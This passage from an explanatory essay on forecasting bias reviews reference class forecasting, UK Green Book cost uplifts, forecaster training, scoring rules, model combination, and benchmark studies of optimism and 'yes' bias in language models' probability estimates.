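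Cotra's model gave AI an 8% chance of arriving by 2030, so an arrival by then wouldn't fully refute it. That outcome would be about six times as likely under a rival forecast of 50%. This is substantial evidence from a single event, but a reader who started out ten times as confident in Cotra's model as in the rival would still narrowly prefer Cotra's.

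## Which corrections work?

Researchers have tested several corrections against construction costs, company sales and world events, but nobody can yet test one against the date when advanced AI arrives. A correction has to match the error. Raising every cost estimate by the same percentage can remove a one-sided bias, but it won't help a planner whose ranges are too narrow. Averaging several forecasts reduces random error but keeps any bias the forecasters share.

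### Reference class forecasting, step by step

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a calculation. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) describes how a planner chooses a set of similar completed projects, compares their results with their estimates, and decides where her own project belongs in the resulting distribution.

Suppose a planner estimates that a tunnel will cost £200 million before any allowance for risk, and finds ten comparable tunnels. Their final costs differed from their estimates by −10%, −2%, 3%, 8%, 12%, 18%, 25%, 40%, 65% and 121%. The percentage she adds to her estimate, called an uplift, depends on how much risk the government will accept. For a 50% chance of staying within budget, she takes the midpoint between the fifth and sixth results, which is 15%, and asks for £230 million. For an 80% chance, she takes the eighth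 result, 40%, and asks for £280 million.

The average overrun in this set is 28%, which makes the tunnel's expected cost £256 million. A government that budgets £230 million for each of many such tunnels will keep about half of them within budget, but its total spending will exceed its budgets by about 11% because a few large overruns outweigh all the savings.

Ten projects are too few for this purpose. If the new tunnel is like the old ones, its overrun is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to eleventh among all eleven tunnels. The chance that it is no higher than the eighth-lowest of the old overruns is therefore 8/11, or 73%, not 80%. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects sets the minimum at 20 projects in *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020), a report for the UK's Department for Transport. The table gives some of the report's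 results, with averages that leave out the most extreme 5% of projects at each end.

| Project type | Projects | Average overrun at final approval | Median overrun | 80% uplift at final approval | 80% uplift at first outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 355 | 30% | 19% | 60% | 121% |
| Road | 977 | 22% | 16% | 47% | 108% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 117 | 28% | 20% | 62% | 123% |
| Buildings | 149 | 44% | 13% | 84% | 145% |

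The last two columns differ by exactly 61 points in every row, so the consultants probably applied one adjustment for early estimates to all four types instead of measuring each type separately. The final-approval figures are therefore more trustworthy than the early-estimate figures.

Most published tests of reference class forecasting are favourable. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 articles. In data on 420 public buildings in Turkey, the method gave the most accurate forecasts before the design stage, but statistical models based on detailed estimates did better afterwards. In Iceland, where transport estimates were already fairly accurate, a researcher found no clear reason to adopt it.

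A class-wide uplift can also stop good projects. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank helped finance. Reference class forecasting prevented some loss-making dams, but it also rejected some whose benefits exceeded their costs, and it didn't improve the dams' overall economic performance. An uplift that is right on average is too high for the best projects in the class. Planners can reduce this problem by combining the class average with evidence about the project itself. In simulated decisions, one such combination had smaller errors than either source alone.

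### What British planners have to do

The UK made reference class forecasting compulsory for large government projects in 2003. The government's current guidance, *The Green Book* (2026), requires officials to raise their first estimates of cost and duration by explicit percentages, and to lower their estimates of benefits. They should base the percentages on their organisation's past forecast errors. Organisations without records of these errors can use the generic figures in the *Green Book supplementary guidance*.

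Officials can reduce the adjustment as they learn more about the project. Suppose the tunnel's planners start with an adjustment of 40%, or £80 million, then spend £10 million on ground surveys that remove a quarter of the risk. The adjustment falls to £60 million, and the total, including the surveys, falls from £280 million to £270 million. This rule makes use of what the planners learn, but it also brings back the inside view, because an optimistic team may overestimate how much risk it has removed.

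The guidance also defines a central estimate as the most likely value, but allows officials to use an average instead. Since a project's most likely cost is usually below its average cost, a team that follows the definition can still start from a number that is too low.

### Did British cost forecasts improve?

Park examined 39 large transport projects that the UK approved after 2003 and completed before 2019. Their costs exceeded their budgets by an average of 5%. An earlier review for the Treasury had found an average overrun of 38% among 50 large public projects.

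Bigger budgets could account for most of that fall. If a project costs 138 against an estimate of 100, raising the budget to 131 cuts the overrun from 38% to 5%, but the project still costs 138. An accurate budget helps a government plan what it can afford, but it isn't evidence that anyone built more cheaply.

The two groups of projects also differ. The earlier review covered large public purchases, whereas 35 of the 39 later projects were roads, which had the smallest average overrun in the table above. Park left out cancelled projects and counted only cost increases that came after full design. Among projects that used private finance, the average overrun rose from 1% before the change to 9% after it, but there were only 11 such projects in the earlier group and 8 in the later one.

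A comparison with the United States avoids some of these problems. Park found that 62% of the British projects stayed within budgets that were meant to give them an even chance. Of 68 American projects planned without reference classes, 53% stayed within budgets that were meant to give them a 70% chance. Chance alone does not plausibly explain the American shortfall. The British result is consistent with well-sized uplifts, since if 39 projects each had an independent, even chance of staying within budget, 24 or more would do so about one time in ten. Using reference classes seems to have centred the British errors near zero, but individual projects remained hard to predict, with overruns ranging from −58% to 176%.

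### Do planners spend the uplift?

An uplift can fail because managers who know that extra money is available may spend it, and planners who expect an uplift may submit a lower estimate. For example, a planner who wants a final figure of £200 million and knows that officials will add 40% can submit £143 million.

The median British project in Park's study finished 4.8% under budget, so managers didn't routinely spend the whole allowance. They may still have spent part of it, but Park compared costs only with budgets. Finding out would require comparing the final costs of similar projects with and without an uplift. The Green Book recommends that the approving organisation usually hold the contingency money itself, so that a project team has to ask for it. This is a sensible precaution, but the guidance includes no measurement of how well it works.

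Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagreed about whether the method can correct deliberate misstatement. Flyvbjerg thought it had little potential where planners' political and economic interests caused most of the error. Kahneman told Park that it should reduce deliberate bias too, if independent agencies check the figures. Park reads the British results as support for Kahneman, but they don't distinguish honest from dishonest estimates, and selection could produce the same overruns without optimism or lying. An uplift corrects the average error whatever its cause, as long as planners don't change their behaviour in response.

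### Structured analogies

Forecasters who have only a handful of similar cases can't calculate a useful distribution. Green and Armstrong (2007) tested an alternative in *Structured analogies for forecasting*. Experts listed as many similar cases as they could, rated how similar each was to the target, and matched each case's outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes. An administrator, rather than the expert, then derived the forecast from those ratings, which makes it harder for an expert to pick a conclusion and then find a case to support it.

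Experts predicted the outcomes of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover and a dispute over water, which the researchers disguised so that the experts wouldn't recognise them. Experts who didn't use structured analogies chose the right outcome 32% of the time, little better than guessing. Those who did were right 46% of the time. The figure was 60% among those who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

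The rise from 32% to 46% is encouraging, though eight conflicts are a small sample. The 60% figure is weaker evidence for the procedure, because experts with relevant experience might have done better anyway. The experiment also asked people to choose between listed outcomes, so it doesn't show that the procedure would produce good forecasts of a growth rate or arrival date.

### Training, teams and counterarguments

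The Good Judgment Project provides stronger evidence about training because it randomly assigned forecasters to receive it or not. The training took less than an hour and, according to the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, taught people to start from base rates, average several judgements, use simple models and watch for common biases. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that it improved Brier scores, a measure of accuracy, by 6% to 11% over four years of tournaments. The Behavioural Insights Team adds that it halved overconfidence and the effect lasted into the following year. Overconfidence in the tournament was already small, so halving it removed only a few percentage points.

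Working in teams, where members could share information and question each other's reasoning, also improved accuracy. But *Bias, Information, Noise*, the study of the same tournaments, found that noise reduction consistently contributed to the gains from both training and teamwork. These remedies may therefore do less to correct an assumption that a whole group shares. Superforecasters, many of whom came from this project, still underestimated AI's progress.

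Calibration training can also lower confidence too much. The Behavioural Insights Team describes a 2024 study by Kelly and Mandel in which the training helped overconfident intelligence analysts but made underconfident ones even less confident on some tasks. An organisation should measure its forecasters' calibration before trying to correct it.

A quicker remedy is to ask people to "consider the opposite". Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing either a high or a low price. Experts who first had to give reasons why that price might be wrong were less influenced by it. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that a similar exercise reduced overconfidence in quizzes, where people became better calibrated after they wrote down reasons against their chosen answers.

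Mussweiler and colleagues based their remedy, considering arguments against the anchor, on the theory that anchoring happens because people selectively recall information consistent with the anchor. Later experiments weakened that theory, so the remedy may work for a different reason, such as making people use more of what they know. The study also tested valuations of only one car, which is weak evidence about a twenty-year forecast, for which a modeller may know few arguments on either side.

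### When do manual adjustments help?

Many companies forecast their sales with software and then let managers adjust the result. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) compared more than 60,000 such forecasts with actual sales at four companies. On average, the managers' adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help, but small ones often made the forecasts worse. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones, which also went in the wrong direction more often. This suggests the managers were optimistic about sales.

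A large adjustment usually has a cause that isn't in the software's data, such as a promotion or the loss of a customer, while a small one may only be a reaction to last month's noise. Suppose the software's forecasts are right on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of 100 units, and a manager adds changes that are unrelated to actual sales and have a standard deviation of 50. The typical error rises from 100 to about 112, even though the manager has introduced no bias.

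Companies can discourage pointless changes to forecasts without banning useful ones. In an experiment by Paul Goodwin (2000), people made fewer harmful adjustments when they had to request each change and give a reason for it. Cotra, however, gave reasons for her adjustment to algorithmic progress, and it still moved her figure away from later estimates. Modellers of AI's arrival also lack the monthly feedback that sales managers get.

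### Safeguards inside the model

A modeller can replace single input values with distributions. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value from each distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a range. The Green Book recommends the technique for costly and risky projects. The simulation shows how known uncertainty affects the result, but if the modeller's input ranges are too narrow, the final range will be too. The planners of the American projects in Park's study used Monte Carlo simulation, and costs still exceeded their budgets much more often than intended. Modellers therefore need to check how often earlier simulated ranges contained the actual result.

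Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when one assumption changes. The Green Book also requires officials to calculate switching values, the points at which a changed assumption would make the preferred option poor value. If the £200 million tunnel would bring benefits worth £300 million, its switching value for cost is an overrun of 50%. Two of the ten past tunnels exceeded that, so the planner might put the chance of a net loss at roughly 20%. Without the past cases, she would know the switching value but not how likely the project was to reach it. Sensitivity analysis shows which assumptions are worth checking, but it doesn't correct a bias, and the case for it rests more on logic than on experiments.

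Modellers could also fix their parameters before they see the model's output. Some physicists similarly hide their results from themselves until they have finished the analysis, and MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) recommended that other scientists adopt the practice. Fixing the parameters first would prevent a modeller from reworking only the drafts that give unwelcome dates, but it would not remove bias from her original choices, and she can often guess which way a parameter will push the result. The effect of this safeguard on the accuracy of speculative forecasts remains largely unmeasured.

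Combining rival models has much better support. In the M4 competition, which Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos ran in 2018 with 100,000 series of economic, business and other data, 12 of the 17 most accurate entries combined several methods. Combining also widens forecast ranges that depend on a single model's structure. In the earlier example of a market that will be worth about 100 or about 160, the modeller who assumed that growth would level off published an 80% range of 81 to 119. If she gives the two models equal weight, her range runs from 87 to 173 and covers 80% of outcomes whichever model is right.

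The competition's forecasts were short-term and based on plentiful data, so the result may not fully apply to speculative questions. In any field, averaging models that share a mistaken assumption doesn't correct it. Cotra's six biological anchors, for example, all relied on similar growth assumptions.

A simple extrapolation is a useful benchmark for any complex model, because individual tournament participants and energy experts have both failed to beat one. If a model was less accurate than the extrapolation on past data, the modeller needs a specific reason to expect it to do better in future. But the benchmark can have the same bias as the model, as it did for energy costs.

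A strictly proper scoring rule gives a forecaster an incentive to be honest, because she can get the best expected score only by stating what she believes. The Brier score is strictly proper for yes-or-no questions. A related rule can score a forecast of a date by adding up the squared errors in her probabilities for successive deadlines, with a lower total being better. Suppose she gives an event a 20% chance of happening by the end of the first year, 50% by the end of the second and 90% by the end of the third, and it happens in the second. The correct answers were 0%, 100% and 100%, so her squared errors are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.01, for a total of 0.30.

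Hoga and Lehmann showed that a scoring rule designed to reward honest forecasts can stop doing so when forecasters prefer early rewards. Scoring rules also can't supply knowledge that forecasters lack. The Good Judgment Project's record doesn't isolate the effect of scoring, because its forecasters also had feedback and practice.

Publishing a record doesn't ensure that forecasters act on it. British law requires the OBR to assess its past forecasts at least once a year, and its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) explains that these assessments help it find persistent bias in its models and judgement. The OBR still took years to give up its forecast of a productivity recovery.

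### Do language models remove human bias?

Developers train language models on human writing and often on people's ratings of their answers, so the models may be biased even though they have no career to protect or project to sell. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested 16 models from eight developers for optimism and pessimism. It used 60 short scenarios about matters such as exams, businesses and health, and asked each model separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%.

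Cho and Koshiyama added the probabilities each model gave for success and failure, then subtracted 100%. They called a positive result optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Fourteen models averaged between 4.2 and 16.6 points. The other two, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, averaged −5.1 and −7.7.

This score is a poor measure of optimism. It equals the probability of success plus the probability of failure, minus 100%, so it treats success and failure identically. A model scores 10 points whether it answers 60% for success and 50% for failure or the reverse. A model that gives every new business a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of failure scores zero, although it is far too optimistic. The benchmark showed that 14 models gave pairs of answers that added up to more than 100% on average, but this may be because they tend to agree with whatever outcome they are asked about.

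The researchers' breakdown supports this reading for at least one model. GPT-5.4-mini's average answers were above 50% for both success and failure, which the researchers call joint inflation rather than directional optimism. Sonnet 4.6's average was 6.6 points below 50% for success and 1.1 points below for failure. That looks more like pessimism, but the scenarios are invented and have no outcomes, so nobody knows whether 50% was the right average. The study also has no human comparison group.

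Some of its other results are still useful. When a scenario stated the base rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, every model's two answers added up to 100%. This shows that a model can repeat a number and subtract it from 100, but not that it can find the right reference class. A warning about optimism lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate by 3.6 points, about a third of its original score of 10. In a smaller trial, scores were positive when models rated the importance of opportunities and risks, and mostly negative when they rated how strongly to recommend acting or not acting.

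Developers' choices also affected the answers. Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. This training lowered the score in all five pairs of Alibaba's Qwen models and raised it in all four pairs of Meta's Llama models. A forecaster who switches assistants may therefore change her forecast without learning anything new.

Real questions are a better test. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked 12 language models 31 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament and combined the answers. The combined forecast was about as accurate as that of 925 people. But the models' average probability of "yes" was well above 50%, although about half of the questions resolved "no", so these models also leaned towards answering "yes". The models and questions are now old, and later models may do better.

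A forecaster can guard against this bias by asking a model for the probability of an event and of its opposite, then rescaling the answers to add up to 100%. The two answers are then consistent with each other, but the probability given to the event can still be systematically too high. Rescaling also doesn't correct a bias that many users share because they consult the same model.
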